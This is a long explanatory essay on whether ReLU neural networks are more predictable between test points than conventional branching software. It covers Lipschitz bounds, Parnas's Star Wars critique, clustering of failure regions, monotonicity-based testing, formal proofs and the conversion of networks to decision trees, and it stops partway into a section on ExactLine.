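# Are neural networks more predictable between test points than conventional software?

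## What it means to predict behaviour between test points

Testing software means running a program on chosen inputs, called test points, and checking the outputs. The test points are nearly always a tiny fraction of the inputs the program could receive, so predicting its behaviour on the rest requires reasoning from tested inputs to untested ones. Engineers routinely reason this way about physical things. For example, a beam that holds one tonne and two tonnes will hold one and a half. Many engineers have denied that this reasoning works for conventional software, meaning programs written as explicit instructions with branches and loops, because a branch can send two almost identical inputs down different paths. The software engineer David Parnas made the best-known statement of that view in the 1980s. Neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, raise the question again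 because many of them compute continuous functions made of flat pieces.

In the simplest case, a system has passed its tests at inputs A and B, and we want to predict what it will do at an input between them. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives the everyday answer that a function that returns the correct square root for 10, 100 and 1,000 "should also do the right thing for any value in between". It acknowledges that a program could behave quite differently at any new value, and attributes the success of testing to programmers' preference for continuous behaviour. The everyday answer therefore assumes some form of continuity, and it is possible to work out how strong that assumption has to be.

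### Distance, continuity and steepness

"Between" has no meaning until a distance between inputs is defined. For single numbers, the obvious choice is the absolute difference. For lists of numbers, there are several choices. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012), which applies these ideas to conventional software, uses the largest change in any one entry and treats lists of different lengths as infinitely far apart. Another choice is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If each of 100 entries changes by 0.01, the first distance is 0.01 and the second is 0.1, so a steepness calculated using one cannot be combined with gaps measured using the other. When inputs have more than one entry, an input's distance from the nearest test point matters more than whether it lies on the line joining two test points.

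A function is continuous at an input if small enough changes to the input keep the change in output as small as one likes. In symbols, f is continuous at x if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x, y) < δ implies |f(x) − f(y)| < ε, where d is the distance between two inputs. A program that returns 0 below 0.45 and 1 from there on is not continuous at 0.45. But branching does not always make a program discontinuous. Code for the absolute value takes one branch for negative numbers and another for positive ones, and as Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, the two branches agree at zero, where the code switches between them.

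Continuity alone is of little use to a tester. It guarantees that the output will change only slightly if the input change is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small that is. The exponential function, for example, is continuous but can magnify small errors enormously. Any program whose inputs are whole numbers is trivially continuous, because the only sufficiently small change to a whole number is no change. Strictly speaking, all input to a digital computer is of this kind.

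The useful notion is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y.

For a function with one input, the Lipschitz constant L is the slope of the steepest line joining any two points on its graph. A Lipschitz constant is "local" when it covers only part of the input space. A function with a jump has no finite L. On a computer, numbers come in tiny steps, so the slope at a jump is finite but far too large to be useful. A program can have a Lipschitz constant for one of its outputs and none for another. For example, in a route-finder with a map of N roads, changing every road length by at most 0.1 changes the length of the shortest route by at most 0.1 × N, but the route itself may switch to a completely different list of roads.

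The margin of a test is the distance between its output and the failure threshold. If outputs above T are failures, the margin at test point xᵢ is T − f(xᵢ).

### The basic guarantee

Suppose a tester has run a system at x₁, …, xₙ, that L is its Lipschitz constant over the whole range of interest, and that every input in the range lies within a distance r of some test point. Take any untested input x and call its nearest test point xᵢ. Then

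f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ) ≤ (largest tested output) + L · r.

The first inequality is the definition of L. The second holds because xᵢ is at most r away and its output is at most the largest tested output. So no output in the range exceeds the largest tested output by more than L · r. If the smallest margin is at least L · r, no input in the range fails.

Suppose a system has one input running from 0 to 1, with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the smallest margin is 0.2. No input is more than 0.05 from a test, so r = 0.05. If L = 3, the possible excess is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is below the margin, so the eleven tests establish the claim for every input between 0 and 1. If L = 30, the possible excess is 1.5, and the tests leave room for a fault, though the system may not have one. Ruling out a fault by testing alone would take a spacing of about 0.013, or 76 tests, which is few enough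 to run easily. With six inputs, a grid that fine has 76⁶ points, about 193 billion.

Control engineers use this guarantee. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) learned a function meant to be negative throughout a band of states surrounding the safe ones. They force it below −γ, where γ is the margin, at sampled points of the band. They then prove that it is negative on the whole band if the gap r around each sample is smaller than γ divided by the local Lipschitz constant there, which is the condition above rearranged. Because the constants are local, the samples need to be closer together only where the function is steep. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) also vary the spacing, but they do so using the margin. In their problem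 it grows towards the interior of the safe set, so they can space their samples more widely there than near its edge.

The same arithmetic can extend an established result to new inputs. In an example from *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), a network's outputs lie between 1 and 8 for all inputs in a square, and the permitted range is −10 to 10. Widening the square by 0.01 on every side adds inputs at most 0.02 from the old ones. With L = 100, the output can change by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10. The larger square is therefore still safe, though the upper bound now equals the permitted maximum.

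A program can stay within a limit and still be wrong, as the square-root example shows. Between 100 and 1,000, the square root never rises faster than 0.05 per unit. A program that is no steeper than that, and exactly right at both ends, could still return anything from about 9.1 to 32.5 at 550, where the correct answer is about 23.5. To bound the error, a tester needs to know the steepness of the difference between the program's output and the right answer. That can be as large as the steepness of the program plus the steepness of the correct function.

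Other properties can also limit a program's output between test points. If the output never falls as the input rises, and the program returns 10 at 100 and 31.6 at 1,000, then we know without using L that every output between those inputs lies between 10 and 31.6. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) develops this idea for control systems with several inputs by covering the input space with boxes and checking conditions only at each box's lowest and highest corners. But "never falls", like L, describes the program's behaviour over all inputs, and some assumption of that kind has to come from outside the test results.

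### A network small enough to compute by hand

A ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") consists of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With one input x and one hidden layer of three units, a network might be

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.4), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.45), h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

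f(x) = s·h₁ − 2s·h₂ + s·h₃

where s is a weight still to be chosen. Each unit switches on at a single point, so the line splits into four stretches.

| Input | Units that are on | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | none | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | first | s(x − 0.4) |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | first and second | s(0.5 − x) |
| above 0.5 | all three | 0 |

The graph is flat except for one tent, which peaks at 0.45 with height 0.05 × s. Each row of the table describes a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network computes one linear formula (strictly, affine, since it may include a constant). The middle column gives the activation pattern, which is the set of units that are on. Researchers often use the term "linear region" more loosely. Neighbouring activation patterns sometimes share one formula, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes, so counting patterns and counting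 formulas can give different totals. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces inconsistencies in earlier papers to their choice of definition.

The three-unit network is more representative than it looks. With a single input, one hidden layer of W units produces at most W bends, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains, and so at most W + 1 pieces. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that the functions ReLU networks can compute, across all depths, are exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions, and that one hidden layer is enough to produce all of them when there is a single input.

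Suppose an output above 0.2 counts as a failure. The eleven tests from before all return 0, whatever s is, so the network passes them all. With s = 3 the peak is 0.15 and the network never fails. With s = 30 the peak is 1.5, more than seven times the limit. The guarantee gave these same two figures as upper bounds, and they are not too loose, because a network with only three units reaches them. The two networks have the same regions, activation patterns and test results. They differ only in steepness, and the steepest slope anyone could estimate from the tested outputs is zero for both.

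L therefore has to come from the network's weights or its design. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes small networks whose architecture fixes L at 1. For other networks, a tight value is hard to find. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) bounds a network's output over a whole region from a finite grid of points. It avoids having to find a tight value by assuming that some constant exists and using a grid step chosen in advance.

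A tester who can see which units are on learns more than one who sees only outputs. At 0.4 none of the three units is on and at 0.5 two are, which reveals a bend somewhere between two tests with identical outputs. Finding that two tests share an activation pattern is more useful. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex region. The straight line between two tests with the same pattern therefore stays in that region, and every output along it is a weighted average of the two tested outputs. This result is exact and requires neither a margin nor a value for L.

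A conventional program that returns 1.5 if x lies between 0.449 and 0.451, and 0 otherwise, passes the same eleven tests. Its author could make the faulty interval a thousand times narrower by editing two constants. A ReLU network can imitate the fault, but it needs a slope of 1,500 to climb from 0 to 1.5 within 0.001 of the centre.

### Interpolation claims and statistical claims

The reasoning so far supports interpolation claims, which concern an untested input and rest on its closeness to test points. A statistical claim is about how often a system fails, and it rests on tests drawn at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. It requires no distance measure or Lipschitz constant, and it holds even if the system's output jumps between nearby inputs. If the failing inputs have total probability p, the chance that N independent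 random tests miss all of them is (1 − p)ᴺ, so a long run of passes makes a large p implausible. But a statistical claim gives no assurance about any particular input, such as one picked by an attacker, and it no longer holds when the profile changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software", which left them little choice but to reason statistically about test results. They therefore require test cases that are statistically representative of operational use.

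A bound on steepness strengthens the statistical argument too. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that language models write to simulate an environment. It proves that if two functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L differ by η at some point, they must differ by more than a tolerance ε at every input within (η − ε)/2L of it. The distance is divided by 2 because both functions can bend towards each other. A large error in a function of limited steepness therefore occupies a region of some minimum size, and random tests spread over that part of the input space have a calculable chance of landing in it. In code with jumps, a large error can occupy an arbitrarily small region.

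### What the comparison depends on

Whether networks are more predictable than programs between tests depends on the number of pieces, their steepness, and the distance from the inputs encountered in use to the nearest test. The number of pieces determines how often two neighbouring tests share a region, which makes exact interpolation between them possible. When they do not share a region, the slopes matter much more than the number of pieces. A sawtooth with a thousand teeth between 0.4 and 0.5 and slopes of 3 never rises above 0.00015, whereas the single tent with slopes of 30 reaches 1.5.

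Distance is the easiest of these to overlook, because r describes the range the tester chose to cover, and a system in use may receive inputs outside it. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a simulated cart moved along a track with a wall. Random trial runs seldom reached the wall, so a simulator program with no wall usually passed its tests. A planner that used this program to choose its moves then drove the cart into the wall in every episode. For functions with L up to 5.77, the tests were dense enough to rule out an error as large as the missing wall, but only within a region that contained 1.9% of the planner's queries.

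## The view that digital systems cannot be generalized from samples

In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays on why he expected the system's software to be untrustworthy. One of them argues that software in general is less reliable than other engineered products because it lacks continuity. Chaudhuri and colleagues argued against this explanation 27 years later, but they still called it accepted wisdom in computer science.

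### Analog, discrete-state and hybrid systems

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) classifies engineered products by the mathematics that describes them. Analog systems, such as amplifiers, have infinitely many stable states within their operating range, and continuous functions describe their behavior. He writes that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises" because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. The engineer designs the system to keep every component within its normal operating range, tests that it does, and relies on mathematical analysis for the rest.

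This description assumes more than continuity. The three-unit network with slopes of 30 is continuous, yet its output between two tests is far from what those tests suggest. "Correspondingly small" is closer to a Lipschitz bound with a modest constant. An amplifier's designer has such a bound because the physics of the components limits how sharply the output can respond within the operating range. So Parnas's contrast depends on whether engineers know in advance how steeply a system's output can change.

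Discrete-state systems have a finite number of stable states. Before computers, engineers built them with so few states that they could test every one. A circuit with ten on-off switches has 1,024 combinations, and anyone who tests them all doesn't need to interpolate. Hybrid systems combine analog parts with a few components, such as diodes, whose equations have discontinuities. Engineers can list the few operating states these components create and apply continuous mathematics within each.

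Computer hardware looks like an exception, since it has an enormous number of states and usually works. Parnas attributes this to manufacturers building it from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can analyse and test exhaustively. Hardware does have design errors, usually in the parts that don't repeat.

Software is a discrete-state system without that repetition, and it has far too many states to test. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Continuous functions don't describe the program either, so engineers can't infer its behavior between tests as they do for analog systems. Parnas calls this a fundamental difference that improved technology will not remove.

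Littlewood and Strigini, who turned to statistical testing because they rejected continuity assumptions, also argue that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too high a level of some identifiable stress factor. Load is a stress factor for a beam. A beam that holds two tonnes will also hold one, because a lighter load is never harder to bear. This inference requires monotonicity but not continuity. Most programs have no input that works like load, so passing a "hard" case doesn't imply that a program will pass easier ones.

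They argue, however, that a system built purely in hardware may be just as difficult to validate if its task is complicated. On this view, the difficulty comes largely from how much engineers ask a system to do, and software makes it easy to ask for more.

### Where a program can jump

A short example in slides by Bushnell (2011) shows how a branch breaks the reasoning between tests:

```
if (x < 0)
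    return 0.0
else
    return cos(x)
```

The cosine of zero is 1, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 as x reaches zero. Tests at −0.1 and 0.1 return 0 and 0.995, which gives a slope of about 5. Tests at −0.001 and 0.001 return 0 and almost exactly 1, which gives a slope of about 500. The estimated slope grows without limit as the two tests move closer to zero, so the program has no Lipschitz constant.

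If we replace cosine with sine, the jump disappears. The sine of zero is 0, so the two sides of the branch have the same value where they meet, as they did in the absolute-value code.

In Bushnell's terms, a program's path is the sequence of branches it takes on a given input. The path condition is what an input must satisfy for the program to take that path, and the path function is what the program computes along it. On a single path the program carries out a fixed series of operations, so if each operation is continuous, the path function is continuous too. Hamlet's *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002) makes the corresponding point that discontinuities can occur only at the borders between paths. Hamlet adds that a tester also needs a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the function can change. A path that returns 1/x for every x above zero has no jumps, but it gets steeper without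 limit as x approaches zero.

Knowing that jumps occur only at borders is less helpful when a program has many borders. Twenty independent branches in a row can produce 1,048,576 paths, and a loop that repeats a variable number of times produces more. Inputs that share an activation pattern in a ReLU network form a convex region, but inputs that share a program path may not, so two tests can take the same path and still have a border between them. If the branch condition is x² > 1, for example, −2 and 2 follow the same path while 0 follows the other. To interpolate between two tests, a tester has to establish that no border lies between them, or that the program doesn't jump at the borders that do.

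### Programs that branch without jumping

Chaudhuri and colleagues show that many standard algorithms meet the second of these requirements, and that software tools can often prove it. Their leading example is sorting. Every classic sorting algorithm contains many branches, yet if no entry in the input list changes by more than some amount, no entry in the sorted list does either. Sorting is therefore 1-Lipschitz under their measure of distance. For instance, sorting (5.0, 5.1, 2.0) gives (2.0, 5.0, 5.1). Changing the input to (5.2, 5.0, 2.1), which moves no entry by more than 0.2, gives (2.1, 5.0, 5.2). The two larger numbers have swapped order, but no entry in the output has changed by more than 0.1.

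Whether the output jumps depends on which output we look at. A program that also reported where each sorted number stood in the original list would give positions 3, 1, 2 the first time and 3, 2, 1 the second, which is a jump. Similarly, the route-finder's shortest route can jump even though the length of that route changes gradually.

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total cost fits within a budget. If each of N items changes in value by at most 0.1, the best total value changes by at most 0.1 × N, but a small change in the budget or the costs can make it jump. Suppose the budget is 10, and the items are a tent that costs 10 and is worth 100, and a stove that costs 4 and is worth 30. The best total value is 100. If the budget drops to 9.99, the tent no longer fits and the best total value drops to 30. The correct answer itself jumps, so a program whose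 output changed continuously with the budget would be wrong.

Chaudhuri and colleagues use a rule for branches to prove that a program doesn't jump. A statement of the form "if B then P₁ else P₂" is continuous if P₁ and P₂ are each continuous and give the same result wherever an arbitrarily small change in the input could flip B. In Bushnell's example, the condition flips at zero, where one branch returns 0 and the other returns 1, so the program fails the check. The sine version passes, as does bubble sort, which repeatedly compares two neighbouring numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger. A tiny change can flip that comparison only when the two numbers are equal, and swapping equal numbers has no effect.

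For a program with loops, the analysis looks for a proof by induction that each pass preserves continuity. It then bounds the slope along each path to obtain a Lipschitz constant. The sine version has slope 0 on one side and at most 1 on the other, so L = 1 and the basic guarantee applies to it as it would to an amplifier. The method never certifies a program whose output jumps, but it can fail to certify a continuous one. It also assumes infinitely precise numbers, which real machines don't have.

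This refutes the idea that branches make software discontinuous. It helps testers less, because only a correct sorting program is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. A faulty one might sort every list properly except those whose first entry lies between 0.449 and 0.451. Testers are trying to find out whether the program is correct, so they need an analysis of its actual code. Chaudhuri and colleagues provide one, but they concede that "complete software systems are rarely continuous". They propose using the analysis to find a program's continuous modules and applying continuous methods to those.

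### Whether failing inputs cluster

Tests can find a program's failures even if its output is discontinuous, as long as the failing inputs form solid regions wider than the spacing between tests. More exactly, a grid of tests with spacing w must hit any failure region that contains a cube of side w aligned with the grid. The usefulness of this result depends on the size of failure regions, which researchers began to measure in the 1980s.

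In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) tried to keep faulty software running by slightly changing any input on which the program failed and trying again. This works only if the program succeeds on some nearby inputs. Their programs came from an earlier experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-interception program from one specification, and the experimenters ran each version on a million random inputs. Each input included a list of radar points with coordinates between −40 and 40.

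An early version of the study, reproduced in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), maps two failure regions. For each map, Ammann and Knight varied two coordinates over a grid and held the others fixed. Both regions were solid at the resolution they used, with no correct outputs inside the boundary. They mapped one region with a grid step of 0.2, but the other needed a step of 0.000001, and its cross-section was about 40 billion times smaller.

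They then took inputs on which a program failed, moved every radar point a short distance in a random direction, and ran the program again. For seven faults, the table gives the average probability that the altered input also failed.

| Fault | Points moved by 0.001 | Points moved by 0.01 | Points moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
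| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For faults 6.2, 9.1 and 7.1, almost every input near a failing input also fails, as the clustering idea predicts. For the other four faults, moving the radar points by 0.001 on a scale 80 units wide escaped the failure almost every time. One of these four is fault 6.3, which has the tiny solid region, so a failure region can be solid and still be no better for a tester than an isolated point. A grid with steps of 0.001 over just two coordinates has 6.4 billion points, and the inputs that Ammann and Knight mapped had 18 or 30 coordinates. The experiment makes escape somewhat easy, because it moves all the radar points at once and a region only has to be thin in one direction for the altered input to land outside it.

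In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Peter Bishop (1993) found that all 30 known faults in two Fortran programs occupied contiguous regions of the input space. The programs were written independently to the same specification for a nuclear reactor shutdown function. For each fault, he started from a failing input and plotted the failures in 15 two-dimensional slices around it. He called the regions "blobs", although many were angular and elongated.

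He also gives reasons to expect this. Typical mistakes, such as misplacing or omitting a boundary between two calculations or entering a wrong value in a table, make an intermediate result wrong over a continuous range of values. If the calculations before and after the mistake are smooth, the failing inputs also form a continuous region. Later steps can shrink this region, for example by clipping an out-of-range value to the correct limit. Earlier steps that jump, or that rise and then fall, can split it into separate regions.

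Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin (1991), in *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions*, describe failure regions similarly by analyzing the code. An input causes a failure if it makes the program reach the faulty statement, the statement produces a wrong value, and that value survives to the output. An analyst can derive these conditions from the program's branches and assignments. The derivation explains why the regions have definite edges, but it does not imply a minimum size, because the conditions can hold over a wide area or a very narrow one, and in several disconnected places.

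The shape of a failure region can matter as much as its volume. One of Bishop's faults caused a failure on only about one in 10,000 random inputs, yet its failure region filled some of his slices completely, because the fault depended on just one or two input variables. Once those had failing values, the others made no difference. If two variables matter, a region of that volume could cover 1% of the range of each. A tester who knew which two to vary could then find it with about 10,000 tests on a grid over them, however many other variables the program has.

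Clustering also makes it harder to judge a program by its record. In control software, each input is usually close to the last one, so a program that starts outside a blob of failing inputs tends to stay outside it for a long time. Bishop simulated a fault that covered 10% of the input space, with inputs that drifted by at most 3% of the range per cycle. If the inputs had been independent, the program would have survived an average of nine cycles between failures. In the simulation, a program that had just begun to succeed lasted more than 100 further cycles on average, and one that had already survived 100 cycles lasted more than 1,000. These long runs of success come from a small part of the input space, so they give little evidence about the rest of it. Failures become more likely when conditions change quickly, as when a pilot aborts a landing.

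The evidence for clustering is good but limited, because it comes from faults that testers had already found. Bishop acknowledges that many of the faults he studied were large ones found during development, unlike those that remain in software in use. Faults with tiny failure regions are the most likely to escape notice. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. It is therefore unwise to assume that the faults left after testing are as large as the ones that testing removed.

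### Combining tests with one proved property

This uncertainty about failure regions doesn't matter if a tester can prove that a program is monotonic, meaning that its output only rises or only falls as its input increases. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013), in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, developed a method for programs that should compute a continuous monotonic function. Software that converts a sensor's raw signal into a temperature or pressure is often of this kind.

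Let f′ be the function that the program should compute and f the one that it does compute, and suppose that both rise. The analyst proves from the code that f never falls as its input increases. The tester then checks that f gives the correct output at a series of inputs x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. For any x between two neighbouring tests xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, the actual output f(x) and the correct output f′(x) must both lie between f′(xᵢ) and f′(xᵢ₊₁). Hence

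|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ f′(xᵢ₊₁) − f′(xᵢ).

The program's output can jump between the tests, but by no more than the difference between the two correct outputs, so continuity is unnecessary. Unlike L in the basic guarantee, the quantity on the right comes from the specification, which the tester knows before running anything.

Testing 1 + 1/r inputs whose correct outputs are evenly spaced is enough to guarantee an error of at most a fraction r of the output range. An accuracy of 1% therefore needs 101 tests. For a square-root program on inputs from 100 to 1,000, the outputs run from 10 to 31.6, so 101 correct results would limit the error to 0.22 everywhere. If the tester spaces the inputs evenly instead, the number of tests is 1 + (1/r) × (steepest slope ÷ average slope), where the slopes are again those of f′. If the steepest slope is twice the average, 1% accuracy needs 201 tests.

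Bishop and colleagues tried the method on an alarm unit they were assessing for use in nuclear power stations. Its software has about 12,000 lines of C and passes each reading through a chain of functions. A chain of monotonic functions is itself monotonic, so they could examine the functions separately. They used Frama-C, a program for analysing C code, to prove that some were monotonic, and argued by hand that others were, including most of an input handler more than 1,000 lines long. The analysis took 15 days and the testing took one. They concluded that, in the configuration they studied, the output was always within 1% of the correct value, so the alarm would work whenever a reading exceeded its limit by more than 1% of the input range. The conclusion depends on the arguments made by hand being correct, but it covers every possible reading, which testing alone could not have done.

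With this method, as with any grid, the number of tests grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If one input needs k tests, n inputs need roughly (nk)ⁿ. At 1% accuracy, this comes to about 41,000 tests for two inputs and 28 million for three. Knowing more about the code can greatly reduce the number. If the program applies one function to each input and adds the results, as it might when averaging successive readings, k tests are enough for any number of inputs. If an analyst can prove that a function of one input is linear, two tests are enough.

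### Proof instead of interpolation

An analyst who can prove the safety property doesn't need to interpolate. Parnas identified logic as the branch of mathematics that could replace continuous functions for software, because it can deal with functions that jump. Suppose we want to prove that Bushnell's program never returns more than 1. If x is negative, it returns 0. Otherwise it returns a cosine, and no cosine exceeds 1. These two cases cover every input, so the jump at zero doesn't matter, and the proof doesn't require test points, a measure of distance or a limit on steepness.

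Parnas was pessimistic about doing this for real programs. In 1985 the logical expressions describing a program were often harder to understand than the program itself, and he thought researchers were far from handling even small software systems. Researchers have since verified some substantial systems. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic C compiler that researchers proved correct in 2005 using a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step. The remaining obstacle was labour. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

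AI has greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This directly confirms Parnas's worry, since the libraries had already undergone automated testing on a scale he could hardly have imagined.

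The proofs cover 239 of the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz feeds inputs to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs hold for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

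Nobody will read all the proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026), and nobody needs to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that AI is well suited to this work because a small, verified program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. People do need to read the statement that the AI has proved and the assumptions behind it.

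Here those assumptions include a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system. If a real machine differs from the model, the guarantee may not hold on it. Bishop and colleagues kept their tests partly because a proof about source code doesn't show that the device runs that code faithfully. Anthropic's proofs avoid some of this problem because they are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. They don't establish that the output is correct, so a library that decoded every photograph as a grey rectangle could satisfy all of them. They also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call.

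Proving that an output is correct requires a precise definition of "correct". Such a definition is easy to write for sorting or square roots. Parnas thought it was impossible for missile defence, where the software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle. The programmers would have had to assume what enemy weapons looked like, and the enemy could have changed those weapons on the day of the attack. The system could then have missed its targets even if it had been proved correct under the programmers' assumptions.

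## The view that neural networks are more predictable than programs

The case that neural networks are more predictable than programs starts from the fact that a ReLU network's output never jumps, even though every unit has a branch and large networks have millions of units. Parnas distrusted interpolation between test points because a program's output can jump wherever two of its paths meet.

### Branches that always match

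Written as code, a ReLU unit is a two-way branch on z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant:

```
if (z > 0)
    return z
else
    return 0
```

Both branches give 0 when z is zero, so the unit satisfies the matching-branches rule that Chaudhuri and colleagues use for programs. Everything else in the network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, which are continuous. A chain of continuous functions is also continuous, so the whole network is continuous, however many units it has.

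A ReLU network is continuous whatever its weights, even if it was trained badly, whereas a sorting program is guaranteed to be continuous only if it is written correctly.

Within a linear region, the output of a network with n inputs follows the formula a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. This formula has n + 1 unknown numbers, so n + 1 tests in the region determine it, as long as the test points are spread out (with two inputs, the three points must not lie on one line). The formula then gives the output everywhere in the region, even at inputs that don't lie between the tests. A path through a conventional program can compute any formula, so no fixed number of tests is enough to determine what it computes.

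A finite network also has a finite Lipschitz constant L. It has finitely many regions, each with a fixed slope, and its output doesn't jump at the borders, so the output can't change faster overall than it does in the steepest region. If no input changes by more than d, a unit's weighted sum changes by at most d times the sum of its weights' absolute values, and ReLU never enlarges a change. Multiplying together the largest such sum of absolute values from each layer therefore gives an upper bound on L.

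For the three-unit network with the tent-shaped output, the first layer contributes 1 and the output layer contributes s + 2s + s, so the bound is 4s, while the true value is s. With s = 3 the network never fails, but using the bound of 12 instead of the true value of 3 raises the possible excess between the eleven tests from 0.15 to 0.6, which is three times the margin. The bound is valid but too loose to certify that the network is safe.

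Engineers have nevertheless built verification methods on such bounds. *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent by Zakrzewski, covers software for tasks such as measuring the fuel in an aircraft's tanks. In it, a neural network replaces a look-up table, which stores outputs for a grid of inputs and interpolates between them. Zakrzewski argues that although training may be unpredictable, a trained network without feedback always gives the same output for the same input, so certifying it should be no harder than certifying the table.

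His procedure divides the input range into small rectangular cells, runs the network at every corner and uses a Lipschitz constant calculated from the weights to bound the output inside each cell. To bound the difference between the network and the table, it also compares their slopes at the corners and bounds how quickly the network's slope can change. This last step requires smooth units, since a ReLU network's slope changes abruptly at a bend. If the bounds are too loose, the engineer repeats the procedure with smaller cells. The table's largest output is still easier to check, because it is the largest stored value. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* extends the approach to networks with polynomial units and describes a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying.

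### A network as a decision tree

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues at TU Dortmund, 2023) shows how to write a ReLU network as an ordinary set of if-then-else statements. The researchers use symbolic execution, which means running the network on variables instead of numbers. For each unit, they record which inputs turn it on and which turn it off. For any given combination of on and off units, the network's output is a single linear formula in the inputs.

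Their example is a network that computes |x − y|. It has two units, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), and adds their outputs. For the input (1, 0), the weighted sums are 1 and −1, so only the first unit is on and the output is 1. In general, two units have four on-off combinations. If only the first is on, the formula is x − y, and if only the second is on, it is y − x. Both weighted sums can't be negative at once. They can both be zero, but only when x = y, where the two formulas agree. The network therefore reduces to:

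```
if (x >= y)
    return x - y
else
    return y - x
```

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network without feedback has an exactly equivalent decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Every condition in the tree is a linear inequality, so no border lies between two tests that reach the same leaf, whereas one may lie between two tests that follow the same path through a conventional program.

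In *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), Schlüter defines a small programming language whose programs can read the input, apply a linear formula and choose between two expressions with if-then-else. These programs can compute every piecewise-linear function, including those with jumps. The piecewise-linear functions without jumps are exactly the ones that ReLU networks compute. A ReLU network is therefore equivalent to a program without unbounded loops, in which all conditions and formulas are linear and the branches agree where they meet. A programmer who accepted the same restrictions would get the same guarantees, so the advantage comes from the restrictions and not from learning from data.

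Converting a small network to a decision tree makes it easier to check. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies this conversion to networks that choose control actions and finds that it can significantly reduce verification time. But the tree needs a leaf for each region's linear formula, and a large network can have far too many regions to list.

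### Finding every bend between two inputs

A tester who only wants to know what happens between two particular inputs doesn't need the whole tree. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where the network's output changes slope.

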